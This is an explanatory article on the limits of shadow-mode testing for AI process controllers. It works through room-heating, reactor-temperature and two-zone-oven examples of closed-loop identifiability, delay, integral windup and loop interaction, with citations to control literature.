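# Why shadow runs of AI controllers do not show how a plant behaves under their control

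## What a shadow run records and what it leaves out

Automatic controllers run industrial plants, data centres and large buildings. Every few seconds or minutes, a controller reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to a valve, pump or heater. Most controllers follow fixed rules or short feedback formulas. Engineers now also build AI controllers, which learn to choose commands by training on recorded data or by trial and error in a simulation.

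Owners are reluctant to hand a working plant to an untried AI controller, so a shadow run is a common early step. The AI controller receives live data from the plant and computes its own commands, but these are only logged, and the existing controller keeps running the plant. Because the AI controller's commands never reach the plant, the run carries almost no risk, but it also can't show how the plant would respond to them.

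### A heated room

A room with an electric heater and a thermostat on a winter day is a simple example of a control system. The room, with its heater and thermometer, is the plant, which is the physical process under control, including its sensors and its actuators (the devices that act on it). The plant's state is described here by the room temperature alone, though a fuller description would add the temperature of the walls. The thermostat is the controller, and the 20 °C on its dial is the setpoint, the value it is set to maintain. The cold outside is a disturbance, an influence that the controller does not set. Feedback means that the heater changes the temperature, and the changed temperature determines what the heater does next.

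*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes how a plant changes over time with one equation, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)). The state at the next time step depends on the present state x, the control action u and the disturbance d, and the function f describes how the plant responds to them. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

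Now the owner buys an AI controller. The thermostat is the incumbent controller and the AI is the candidate. In a shadow run the thermostat goes on heating the room while the candidate's outputs go into a file. In advisory mode a person reads the candidate's recommendation and may act on it. In closed loop the candidate commands the heater, and its next reading is partly its own doing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same line: shadow mode is passive, whereas an A/B test is active, since part of the real operation then runs under the new policy. (Usage varies. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use "shadow mode" for a way of training a controller beside a conventional one.)

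### The same plant with a different action

Write a(t) for the incumbent's action and c(t) for the candidate's.

| | Shadow run | Closed loop under the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), d(t)) | x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(t), d(t)) |
| What happens to c(t) | It goes into the log | It goes to the plant |
| What the candidate reads next | The result of the incumbent's action | The result of its own action |

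The disturbance d is the term that a shadow run records correctly, because the weather is the same whichever controller runs the heater. But some disturbances do depend on the control, such as when people open windows because a room is too warm.

The log does not contain the plant's response to the candidate's action c(t), except where both controllers chose the same action. Less obviously, it also omits the states that the candidate's actions would have led to. From the second step onward, a plant under the candidate's control would be in a different state, so the log records the candidate's outputs for a different series of readings from the one it would receive in control. The function f is the same physical law in both columns, but the log samples it only at the incumbent's actions, in the states those actions led to.

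Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and that each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures and gains 1 °C for each kilowatt of heating. The thermostat supplies 2 kW, which replaces the loss at 20 °C. The candidate computes 1.5 kW whenever it reads 20 °C. After a day the log has 24 identical lines, each showing 20 °C, 2 kW applied and 1.5 kW proposed.

Connect the candidate and the first hour ends at 19.5 °C, a reading that appears nowhere in the log. What follows depends on how the candidate responds to it:

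- A candidate that supplies 1.5 kW whatever the temperature lets the room drift down to 15 °C.
- One that adds half a kilowatt for every degree below 20 settles at about 19.2 °C, which most people would not notice.
- One that adds 2.5 kW per degree overcorrects. The hourly temperatures run 19.5, 20.3, 19.0, 21.1, and the room keeps swinging.

All three leave the same shadow log. An engineer can fill in half of what the log leaves out without touching the heater, since the candidate is software and can be given 19.5 °C to see what it outputs. The room's response to 1.5 kW is known here only because the example came with an equation. For a real plant, somebody has to estimate f, and two plants that respond differently to the candidate can fit the same log. Real logs contain more variation than this one, because weather and use move the plant around its setpoint. That variation helps in estimating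 f near the states the incumbent visits, but much less beyond them.

Replacing the controller that was active during data collection with a learned one changes the state distribution, meaning how often the plant visits each condition. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) gives a general formula for this shift. For small deviations in a stable loop, it is approximately (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃, where Λθ̃ is the push that the learned controller's error gives the plant at each step, and Φ describes how much of a deviation carries over into the next step.

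With one variable, the shift is the push divided by (1 − φ), where φ is the carry-over. The first candidate in the room has a push of −0.5 °C and a φ of 0.9, so the shift is −5 °C. The second has the same push but a φ of 0.4, so the shift is −0.83 °C. The third has a φ of −1.6, which is outside the range from −1 to 1 where the formula holds, and the room never settles. The log contains the half-kilowatt difference, but it does not directly measure the carry-over, which depends on both the candidate and the plant.

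### Two scores from one log

A shadow run is a kind of open-loop evaluation, meaning a test on data that the candidate's actions did not influence. People compute two different scores from such tests.

Action agreement measures how closely the candidate's logged actions match the incumbent's. In the room, the candidate's action differs from the incumbent's by 0.5 kW. Prediction error measures how far a model's forecast departs from what the plant then did. If the candidate contains a model that forecasts 20.1 °C and the thermometer then reads 20.0 °C, the error is 0.1 °C. A controller can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and a controller without a forecasting model has no prediction error.

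*BALLAST* (2026) describes a security scheme for industrial control systems that keeps altering a plant's configuration so that attackers face a moving target. For a new site, it proposes 14 days of shadow mode, during which a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the live plant) learns the site's behaviour. The only condition for starting the alterations is that the twin's prediction error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. This is a sensible check that the twin can follow the plant as it is, but the scheme alters nothing during those 14 days, so the error only measures how well the twin predicts an unaltered plant.

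Better action agreement on recorded data does not always mean better closed-loop control. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) compares networks trained to reproduce an expert controller's actions. One type of network matched the expert's recorded actions better when it was given past readings, but it failed every closed-loop trial with or without them. Among all the methods compared, the one with the lowest offline action error did not have the lowest closed-loop error.

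### How practitioners describe the stage

In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for deploying AI control of liquid cooling in data centres. The group, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built a simulation of the cooling system of Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The controller first trains in that simulation, where operators also develop guardrails that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits. It then moves to a smaller physical cooling testbed. In the third phase it runs in shadow mode in a real data centre, where staff log its decisions and compare them with those of the existing control system. In the fourth phase it controls a non-critical part of the facility under supervision.

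The plan is more careful than most short descriptions of the practice, since it puts a physical testbed before the shadow phase and a restricted trial after it. But it still claims too much for the shadow phase. Naug and colleagues write that this phase lets operators "verify performance on real-world data without any risk". Operators can verify that the new controller computes decisions on real data and see how those decisions differ from the present ones, but the energy used and temperatures held during the run reflect the performance of whichever controller is running the plant.

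Commercial shadow runs look similar. Imubit sells AI controllers to refineries and other process plants, and its undated web page *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop* describes a validation period in advisory mode. The controller reads live data and recommends moves without writing any setpoints, and the plant's team compares the recommendations with what the operators did. Imubit suggests prediction accuracy and operator confidence as criteria for moving on from this period, but concedes that no universal formal benchmark exists. A vendor's page is evidence of what vendors do, but not of whether it works. The concession is still useful because a vendor would have good reason to name a benchmark if there were one.

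### Why a disagreement has no score

Where the log reads 2 kW applied, 1.5 kW proposed, the candidate may have made a sound estimate that heat stored in the walls will keep the room warm through the evening. Or somebody may have entered its comfort limit as 15 °C instead of 19 °C. The log line is the same in both cases. Because the thermostat supplies 2 kW regardless, the room never gets cold, and the run doesn't test whether the stored heat would have been enough.

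Good strategies can look odd before they are tried. At Google's data centres, operators first vetted an AI system's cooling recommendations and carried them out by hand. A later system controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the first system to spread the cooling load over more equipment, and that the second surprised them by producing colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. These are the company's own accounts. Scoring a log by its agreement with established practice would have penalized both strategies.

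Bad strategies look just as odd in a shadow log. In the Frontier simulation, Naug and colleagues replaced only the cooling-tower controller with a learned one, using two different training algorithms, and kept rule-based control around the servers. The all-rules baseline used 237 kW at the towers and kept server temperatures in range 77% of the time. One learned controller raised tower power to 246 kW and kept temperatures in range 79% of the time. The other cut power to 208 kW but kept temperatures in range only 45% of the time. A shadow log would have recorded each as a column of tower setpoints that differed from the baseline's. The simulation showed their effects on power and temperature because the setpoints were applied there.

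*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (Wu, Cao and Cao, 2025) uses the candidate's own model to fill in the missing consequences for a drum that moistens and heats tobacco. Its "advisor mode" replays 16 recorded production batches. At each step the controller reads the recorded state and proposes an action, and its internal model predicts the next state under that action. The replay then discards the prediction and returns to the recorded state. The predicted values cluster more tightly around their targets than the recorded ones did. Wu and colleagues present this as potential for improvement, but acknowledge that no closed-loop trajectory exists.

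The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons that would apply to many replays of this type. The same model chooses the actions and scores them, so an error that leads it to choose a poor action can also lead it to score that action well. The replay returns to the recorded data at every step, which prevents errors from building up. This matters because tobacco takes five to eight minutes to cross the drum. The recorded values also include any random disturbance that arrived in the next step, while the predictions leave it out, so the predictions would tend to be less scattered even if the controller had proposed exactly what the operators did.

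Disagreement with the incumbent controller is not in itself a bad sign. Lippi derives a performance penalty for any shift away from the incumbent's operating point, but assumes that this point is already a local optimum. Owners would have little reason to buy a new controller if they believed this about their plant.

### What a shadow run does test

The things that a shadow run tests well are mostly unglamorous, and they sink projects:

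- Sensor interfaces. A wrong tag, unit or timestamp shows up as soon as live data arrive. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, lists mismatched protocols and data formats among the risks of adding AI to industrial systems.
- Computing time. The candidate has to return an answer before the next control step, on the hardware and network that the site actually has.
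- Missing and faulty data. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a building-control project whose team needed alarms and watchdog programs for network failures, service interruptions and fouled sensors.
- Outputs outside permitted limits. Engineers can count how often the candidate proposes a forbidden setpoint, and under what conditions.
- Real weather and load. The candidate meets the plant's actual mornings, heat waves and shutdowns, though a two-week run covers two weeks of them. A longer run can also expose model drift, another entry on CISA's list, in which a model loses accuracy as the plant departs from its training data.

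This list is also the best argument for starting with a shadow run. Such faults are common and have little to do with the quality of the control strategy, but if they first appear while the candidate is in control, they cause discomfort, lost product or damaged equipment. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reports that 15 of 59 test days went on commissioning and debugging. A shadow run lets a team do the data-input and computation parts of that work while the old controller still heats the house. Failing a shadow run is also more conclusive than passing one, because a candidate that misses its deadlines on live data is unfit for the plant in its current form, whatever the plant's dynamics.

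Shadow runs can also catch faults that simulation misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI components, with robots and similar embodied agents as its case study, first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow deployment. Sandbox testing revealed 60% of the detected faults, and shadow deployment revealed the other 40%. One type, instability in how a component retries a failed operation, appeared under live timing but never in the sandbox.

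Sometimes a shadow run even yields a number that remains valid in closed loop. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) derives a single gain for a robot's control policy by running the policy on recorded demonstrations, without operating a robot or simulator. When the researchers derived the gain again from closed-loop runs, they got values within 0.05 of the first ones and about the same success rates. The demonstrations were evidently close enough to the states the policy reaches by itself. To establish that, the researchers ran the policy in closed loop for five episodes on each task.

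## A reactor temperature loop: two plants that give the same shadow log

This example uses two different chemical reactors that fit the same shadow log. Readers can repeat most of the arithmetic below in a spreadsheet.

### Two reactors under one controller

Water flows through a jacket around the reactor, and a valve sets the mix of hot and cold. Once a minute the controller reads the temperature and moves the valve. Let x be the temperature's deviation from the setpoint in °C. Let u be the valve's distance from its usual middle position, on a scale where the full range is 100 units and a positive u means more heat. The reactor then follows

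x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise.

The number a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one minute if the valve stayed in its usual position. The number b is how many degrees one unit of valve movement adds by the next reading. The noise represents small random disturbances, such as variations in the incoming feed. It has a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.1 °C and is independent from one minute to the next.

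The incumbent controller uses u = −2x, so it takes off two units of heating for every degree above the setpoint. The multiplier 2 is its gain. Putting this rule into the equation gives

x(t+1) = (a − 2b) x(t) + noise.

Plant A is an ordinary vessel that loses heat to its surroundings, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Plant B, with a = 1.1 and b = 0.2, contains a reaction that gives off heat and speeds up as it warms, so a deviation grows by 10% a minute unless the controller acts. Under the incumbent controller, both reactors follow x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + noise, because 0.9 − 0.2 and 1.1 − 0.4 both equal 0.7.

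With the same noise, the two logs would be identical in both the valve and temperature columns. Every possible log, however long, is equally probable on plants A and B, so an engineer who thought A three times as likely as B before the shadow run has no reason to change that estimate afterwards.

The candidate's logged outputs don't help either. If the candidate uses u = −11x, its column in the log is the incumbent's column multiplied by 5.5, so it describes the candidate but adds no information about the reactor.

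Prediction error doesn't show which plant is running either. A model with plant A's numbers and a model with plant B's numbers both forecast 0.7x(t), and the error in both forecasts is exactly the noise, so a digital twin of the wrong reactor would pass any test of its forecasts during the shadow run.

### An aggressive candidate and a gentle one

As in the heated room, the carry-over is the factor that multiplies the deviation each minute, so deviations die away only if it lies between −1 and 1. A negative carry-over makes the temperature jump from one side of the setpoint to the other.

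| Controller | Factor on plant A | Factor on plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, u = −2x | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Aggressive candidate, u = −11x | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Gentle candidate, u = −0.4x | 0.86 | 1.02 |

Suppose the aggressive candidate takes over when the reactor is 1 °C too warm. On plant A, the next deviations are −0.2 and 0.04 °C, and they are soon too small to distinguish from the noise. On plant B, they are −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33 °C, and the swings grow by 10% a minute. Once the swings pass about 4.5 °C, the candidate's commands exceed the valve's limit of 50 units in either direction. The swings then stop growing, but the temperature keeps alternating every minute between roughly 5 °C too hot and 5 °C too cold, while the valve moves from one end of its range to the other.

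On plant B, the gentle candidate removes too little heat to hold back the reaction, even though it looks like the cautious choice. A temperature deviation doubles about every 35 minutes without oscillating. An operator could easily mistake the first hour of this growth for an ordinary disturbance.

Action agreement would have given no warning. Under the incumbent, the temperature typically deviates from its setpoint by 0.1/√(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.14 °C. The aggressive candidate's outputs differ from the incumbent's by about 1.3 units (9 × 0.14) on a 100-unit valve, and the gentle candidate's by about 0.2 units (1.6 × 0.14). A reviewer would probably call both close agreement. The differences are small because the incumbent keeps the temperature close to its setpoint, and they would grow in closed loop on plant B.

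Rejecting the aggressive candidate as a precaution would also forgo an improvement on plant A, where it would reduce the typical deviation from 0.14 °C to 0.10 °C. The gentle candidate would raise it to 0.20 °C. The aggressive candidate is therefore the best of the three controllers on plant A, but its shadow log is the same on the other plant, where it is unusable.

### How feedback hides the plant's parameters

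Control engineers have known about this problem for half a century. It belongs to system identification, the branch of the field that estimates a plant's equation from measurements. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) surveys the difficulties of doing this while a controller is running. One of its examples is a general form of the reactor loop, in which the plant has two unknown parameters and the controller multiplies the output by a fixed gain.

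Their result, in the reactor's notation, is that adding any number γ to b and 2γ to a leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Applying this change to plant A with γ = 0.1 gives plant B. They point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help, and the calculation above already used it. Parameters are called non-identifiable when different values fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, had already derived the exact conditions for recovering the parameters of a plant with one input and one output. They assumed a linear, unchanging, noise-free controller and no signal added from outside.

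Careless fitting can get the direction of the valve's effect wrong, which is worse than an ambiguous result. Suppose a learning algorithm predicts the next temperature from the valve position alone. Since x(t) = −u(t)/2 throughout the log, the fitted model for both plants is x(t+1) = −0.35u(t), which would mean that extra heating cools the reactor. Gustavsson and colleagues describe a related error, in which standard correlation and spectral methods, applied directly to closed-loop data, return the inverse of the controller instead of the plant. For this reactor, that inverse is minus half a degree per valve unit. An AI controller trained on such a log without allowing for the incumbent's rule could learn to heat a reactor that is already too hot.

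### What can settle the matter

For a candidate with u = −kx, the factor on any reactor that fits the log is 0.7 + (2 − k)b. The log determines the 0.7 but not b. For any k other than 2, a large enough b makes the loop unstable, so the log alone cannot show that a candidate of this form is stable unless the candidate is a copy of the incumbent.

The candidate may still be safe, and an engineer may be able to find out before connecting it. With k = 2.1, for example, the loop becomes unstable only if b exceeds 17, and any engineer would have noticed a reactor warming by 17 °C within a minute of a one-unit valve movement. The closer the candidate is to the incumbent, the less the engineer needs to know about b, which is one reason to blend the two controllers' outputs at first.

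Moderate knowledge of the plant is often enough:

- If b is positive and no larger than 0.2, every gain from just above 0.5 to just below 10.5 is stable. A candidate with k = 5 would then be stable on both A and B, although nobody knows which of them the plant is.
- If the engineer knows that the reactor cools by itself, a is below 1. Since a = 0.7 + 2b, b is below 0.15, and every gain from 0 to about 13 is stable. Both candidates pass.
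- If the engineer knows a exactly, perhaps from an earlier cooling test, then b follows from the log.

So one fact about the chemistry can distinguish the two plants, which a shadow run of any length cannot. This is a good reason for a process engineer to attend when the software team presents its log.

An engineer can also change how the plant runs while collecting the data. Gustavsson and colleagues show that alternating between two different gains is enough for a plant like this one. With a gain of 3 instead of 2, the factor would be 0.6 on plant A and 0.5 on plant B. Adding small deliberate variations to the valve position, called excitation, also works. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) states the requirement as a condition that the recorded inputs and states vary independently of each other. This log does not meet the condition, because every valve entry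 is −2 times the temperature beside it. For linear plants whose data meet it, the paper gives a way to calculate whether a candidate gain is stable without connecting it.

The owner doesn't have to switch off the incumbent for any of this, because feedback alone doesn't make an experiment uninformative. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a first-order plant (one whose next value depends only on its latest value and input) with a limit on how much its output could vary. The most informative experiments kept a controller running and either added a test signal or alternated between two controllers. Except in a degenerate case, every experiment without feedback gave less accurate estimates.

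In a real log, the valve column is never exactly −2 times the temperature column, because the controller rounds its outputs and operators change setpoints. Suppose the incumbent rounds to the nearest tenth of a unit. The rounding errors have a typical size of 0.03 units and act as a very weak excitation. By the usual regression formula, about 19,000 readings, or 13 days, would separate b = 0.1 from b = 0.2 by four standard errors. Relying on this would be unwise, because the rounding changes the temperature by only a few thousandths of a degree, and a slightly sticky valve or a slow drift in the feed would swamp that effect. A few recorded setpoint changes would help far more, because each of them moves the valve for a reason other than the temperature.

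### One minute of delay

The fact that the reactor cools by itself was enough to pass the aggressive candidate only because the equation contained no delay. Suppose that on plant A the hot water takes an extra minute to reach the jacket:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t−1).

With u = −kx, this becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.1k x(t−1).

We can find when the loop is stable by assuming that every step multiplies the deviation by the same number z, which gives z² − 0.9z + 0.1k = 0. For gains above about 2, the two solutions are complex numbers of equal magnitude, and the temperature swings back and forth. The magnitude is the factor by which the swings change in size at each step. The product of the solutions is 0.1k, so the magnitude is √(0.1k), and the swings die away only if k is below 10. Without the delay, plant A would have been stable at any gain below 19.

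At k = 11 the magnitude is √1.1, or about 1.049, so the swings grow by 4.9% a step. The angle θ of the complex pair gives the period: cos θ = 0.9/(2 × 1.049), so θ is about 64.6 degrees, and a full cycle of 360 degrees takes about 5.6 steps. Starting 1 °C too warm with the valve in its usual position, and leaving out the noise, the readings are

1.00, 0.90, −0.29, −1.25, −0.81, 0.65, 1.47, 0.61, −1.07, −1.63.

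After about half an hour, the swings are large enough to drive the valve to the ends of its range. They then stop growing but continue at 5 to 6 °C on either side of the setpoint, even without an outside disturbance.

Gain, delay and phase explain why this happens. Gain is output per unit of input, such as valve units per degree for the controller and degrees per valve unit for the reactor. Multiplying the gains around the loop gives the size of a correction relative to the deviation that caused it. Delay is the time before a correction begins to act. Phase is lateness as a fraction of the swing's cycle, so being one minute late barely matters for a swing that takes an hour but matters a great deal for one that takes six minutes.

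At the limit of k = 10, a cycle lasts 5.7 minutes. The one-minute delay makes the correction late by 0.18 of a cycle, and the reactor adds another 0.32 because its temperature builds up gradually after the heating changes. The total lag is half a cycle, so cooling ordered when the reactor is hottest has its full effect when the reactor is coldest. The correction is also exactly as large as the deviation that caused it, so the swings continue unchanged. A higher gain makes the correction too large and the swings grow, while a lower gain lets them fade.

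The incumbent never causes this. Its gain is k = 2, for which the two solutions are 0.5 and 0.4. Both are real and positive, so a deviation shrinks without crossing the setpoint. The shadow log would show a steady reactor temperature and a candidate that proposes somewhat larger valve movements.

An attentive engineer might notice from the log that the next temperature depends on the last two readings and suspect a delay. But consider a reactor that has no delay and a longer memory:

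x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.2x(t−1) + 0.1u(t).

Under the incumbent's u = −2x, both this reactor and the delayed one follow x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.2x(t−1), so they again produce the same log. When the candidate, with gain 11, controls this reactor, the x(t) terms cancel because 1.1 − 1.1 = 0, leaving x(t+1) = −0.2x(t−1). A deviation then shrinks to a fifth of its size every two minutes, whereas the delayed reactor oscillates with growing amplitude under the same controller. Both reactors cool by themselves, so the property that distinguished A from B does not distinguish these two.

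Somebody who was certain that the plant had one minute of delay and no memory beyond that could calculate both parameters from the log. The first coefficient gives a = 0.9, and the second gives b = 0.2/2 = 0.1. Gustavsson and colleagues show more generally that a long enough delay in the plant, or a complex enough controller, can make the plant identifiable even under fixed feedback. But their condition depends on the plant's true order (how many past values influence the next one), which they show cannot be confirmed from data recorded under such a controller. That knowledge has to come from pipe lengths, pump speeds and earlier tests.

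### Textbook pairs

Control textbooks use similar pairs of plants to warn students against judging a plant by how it responds without feedback. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control-engineering software, works through two pairs from *Feedback Systems*, a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray.

One pair consists of the plants 100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). These expressions are transfer functions, which describe how a plant's output responds to its input. Given a constant input of 1, the output of each plant climbs towards 100 over a few seconds. The only difference is that the second plant has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. When the tutorial adds measurement noise to the test data, it becomes very hard to tell which plant produced them. But under a controller that feeds back the error at a gain of 1, the first plant settles and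 the second is unstable, because the lags make the corrections late, as in the delayed reactor. Reducing the gain to 0.2 makes the second plant stable, and the gain would then have to rise more than fourfold to make it unstable again.

These two plants are easier to tell apart than A and B. Their responses differ slightly just after the input changes, so a better sensor and faster sampling would separate them. A and B produce exactly the same temperatures under the reactor's incumbent controller, so a better thermometer would not help.

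The other pair, 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1), is closer to a shadow run, in which a controller is already connected. Without feedback, the output of 100/(s − 1) runs away while that of 100/(s + 1) settles, so the two are easy to tell apart. With feedback at a gain of 1, they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), and their responses are almost the same. The strong feedback hides that one of the plants is unstable by itself. If a much weaker controller with a gain of 0.005 replaces it, the denominators become s + 1.5 and s − 0.5, and the unstable plant runs away again. In the same way, plant B ran away under the gentle candidate.

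The ν-gap, which FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* lists as the Vinnicombe metric, measures how differently two plants can behave once feedback is connected, on a scale from 0 to 1. JuliaControl computes a gap of 0.89 for the pair with the hidden lags and 0.02 for the pair with the hidden instability. A controller that stabilizes one plant with a certain margin is guaranteed to stabilize every plant whose gap from that plant is no larger than the margin. The guarantee doesn't cover the weak controller, because its margin on the stable plant is only about 0.015, below the 0.02 gap. To use the guarantee on a real reactor, an engineer would need an equation for the plant, or at least a bound on how far it could be from the model.

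## A supervisory controller placed above existing control loops

The reactor's controller moved the valve itself, but AI controllers in industry usually work one level higher, as supervisory controllers. They set targets, called setpoints, for the plant's existing control loops, which move the valves. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which a high-level controller sends setpoints to PID controllers that connect directly to the sensors and actuators. It cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

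PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative. If the error is the setpoint minus the reading, a PID controller computes

output = kp × error + ki × (sum of past errors) + kd × (latest change in the error).

The proportional term responds to the present error, as the reactor's controllers did. The integral term keeps moving the valve until the error is zero. The derivative term corrects for where the error is heading, and many installations leave it out.

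Safety logic usually sits between the supervisory controller and the PID loops. It may clip a setpoint to a permitted range, limit how fast the setpoint can change, or reject it and go back to the old rules. The plant a supervisory candidate controls therefore includes the PID loops and the safety logic as well as the pipes and boilers. In a shadow run, all of these respond to the incumbent's setpoints.

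### Integral windup and the handover

Suppose the candidate adjusts a boiler's setpoint in a heating network to keep the water reaching a workshop at 70 °C, while the incumbent holds that water at 69 °C. Every three minutes, the candidate adds 0.1 times the error to its boiler setpoint.

During a shadow run, the error stays at 1 °C because the candidate's output never reaches the boiler. The logged setpoint therefore rises by 0.1 °C per step and is 50 °C above its starting value after 500 steps (25 hours).

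The same candidate would behave normally in closed loop. Suppose each extra degree on the boiler setpoint warms the workshop's water by one degree before the next step. Each move then removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the setpoint levels off 1 °C above its old value. A reviewer who saw a rise of 50 °C in the shadow log would probably reject the controller even though it is sound.

Control engineers call this integral windup, and they usually meet it when an actuator reaches its limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control opens the throttle fully on a steep hill. The car stays below its set speed for about 20 seconds, and the integral term grows throughout. When the car regains its set speed, the controller's output is still above the throttle's limit, so the car overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle. In a shadow run, the actuator never responds to the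 candidate. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, a set of university course notes, includes actuators that do not respond to their inputs among the situations anti-windup methods must handle.

Connecting the candidate in this wound-up state would be worse than rejecting it. If the safety logic caps the boiler setpoint at 10 °C above its present value, the workshop's water reaches 79 °C, and the candidate subtracts 0.9 °C from its sum at each step. The sum has to fall from 50 to 10 before the boiler setpoint moves, which takes 45 steps, or more than two hours of overheating.

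The usual remedy is back-calculation, also called tracking, which Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, describe as the most widely implemented anti-windup method in industry. At every step it pulls the controller's sum towards the output that the plant actually received:

new sum = old sum + 0.1 × error + r × (applied output − controller's own output).

In a shadow run, the plant receives the incumbent controller's output. With r = 1, the candidate starts every step from the incumbent's setpoint, and its logged proposal is always 0.1 °C above that setpoint.

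Operators need the same mechanism when they switch a controller from manual to automatic. The controller computes its own output during manual operation, and if this differs from the manual output, the valve jumps at the switch. Bumpless transfer means making the two outputs equal at that moment, as Åström and Hägglund explain in *Implementation*, a chapter of their textbook on PID control. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, applies the same method to a controller that is on standby while another runs the plant, as the candidate is at the end of a shadow run.

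But resetting the sum makes the log less useful for evaluation, because the log now contains 500 copies of the same first move. They show that the candidate would raise the setpoint by 0.1 °C, but not when it would stop. If the pipes delayed the effect of each move by an hour, this candidate would cause growing swings, as in the delayed reactor, but the log would look the same. Bumpless transfer smooths the candidate's first minute in control but doesn't affect the next few hours.

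A weaker pull towards the incumbent doesn't solve this. The logged proposal settles 2 °C above the incumbent's setpoint with r = 0.05 and 0.5 °C above it with r = 0.2. Both offsets follow from the engineer's choice of r and carry no information about the boiler.

Learned controllers can carry memory in other forms. Some take their own previous action as an input, and recurrent neural networks keep an internal state from step to step. Caparroz and colleagues note that internal states other than the integral can also become inconsistent with what the actuator did. Åström and Murray describe, for example, a controller that estimates the plant's state from the command it sent, although a saturated actuator applied something else. Their fix is to give the estimator the applied command. In a shadow run this keeps the estimate accurate, but the candidate's memory then comes from the incumbent's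 operation, so the log still doesn't show how the candidate behaves when its memory comes from its own.

### Two loops that share a plant

So far we have assumed that the candidate is the plant's only controller. Real plants have many control loops, and changing one can destabilize another that was left unchanged.

Consider an oven with two heating zones, each with its own heater and controller. Some of the heat from each heater reaches the neighbouring zone. Once the temperatures have settled, changes u₁ and u₂ in the heaters change the zone temperatures by

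y₁ = u₁ + 0.8u₂

y₂ = 0.8u₁ + u₂.

The gain matrix is [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]. If controller 2 does nothing, one extra unit on heater 1 warms zone 1 by 1 °C. If controller 2 holds zone 2 at its setpoint, it has to cancel the heat that reaches zone 2 from heater 1, so u₂ = −0.8u₁. The temperature change in zone 1 is then y₁ = u₁ + 0.8u₂ = u₁ − 0.64u₁ = 0.36u₁. The gain from heater 1 to zone 1 is therefore 0.36 instead of 1, smaller by a factor of 2.78.

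An engineer who tunes loop 1 while the incumbent holds zone 2 tightly will find heater 1 weak and compensate with larger heater moves. Suppose controller 1 acts once a minute and changes its heater by 2.78 units per degree of error, while loop 2 is fast enough to settle between these moves. Each move multiplies the error in zone 1 by 1 − 2.78 × (gain of heater 1). With a gain of 0.36 the factor is zero, so one move removes the whole error. If the gain doubles to 0.72, the factor is −1 and the swings never fade, so loop 1 is stable only if the gain stays below that value.

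If a gentler candidate controller replaces the one on zone 2 and removes k units of heating for every degree above the setpoint, the gain of heater 1 becomes 1 − 0.64k/(1 + k).

| Controller on zone 2 | Gain of heater 1 | Factor on zone 1's deviation, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, holds zone 2 at its setpoint | 0.36 | 0 |
| Candidate with k = 1 | 0.68 | −0.89 |
| Candidate with k = 0.5 | 0.79 | −1.19 |
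| No response at all | 1.00 | −1.78 |

With k = 0.5, the swings in zone 1 grow by 19% a minute, even though controller 1 has not changed. In a shadow run of this candidate, the incumbent would still control zone 2 and the gain of heater 1 would stay at 0.36, so zone 1 would look steady. The team would also be unlikely to find the problem in the log, because they would be reviewing proposals for zone 2.

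A supervisory candidate can have the same effect without replacing any loop. If it writes a setpoint that zone 2 cannot reach, heater 2 goes to its limit and stays there. Controller 2 can then no longer respond to heat from the neighbouring zone, the gain of heater 1 rises to 1.0, and zone 1's temperature begins to oscillate. Skogestad and Postlethwaite, in their textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, warn that detuning or saturating one loop can destabilize a whole system, though they discuss a less favourable kind of coupling than the oven's.

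Bristol (1966), in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, introduced the standard way to quantify such effects. Åström and Hägglund derive it in their chapter *Interaction*. The relative gain λ is the ratio of a loop's gain with the other loops open to its gain with the other loops holding their outputs exactly. For a plant with two inputs and two outputs,

λ = g₁₁g₂₂ / (g₁₁g₂₂ − g₁₂g₂₁),

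where g₁₂ is the effect of input 2 on output 1, and so on. The oven has λ = 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. The relative gain array lists this ratio for every pairing of an input with an output, and its rows and columns each sum to 1, so the oven's array is [2.78, −1.78; −1.78, 2.78].

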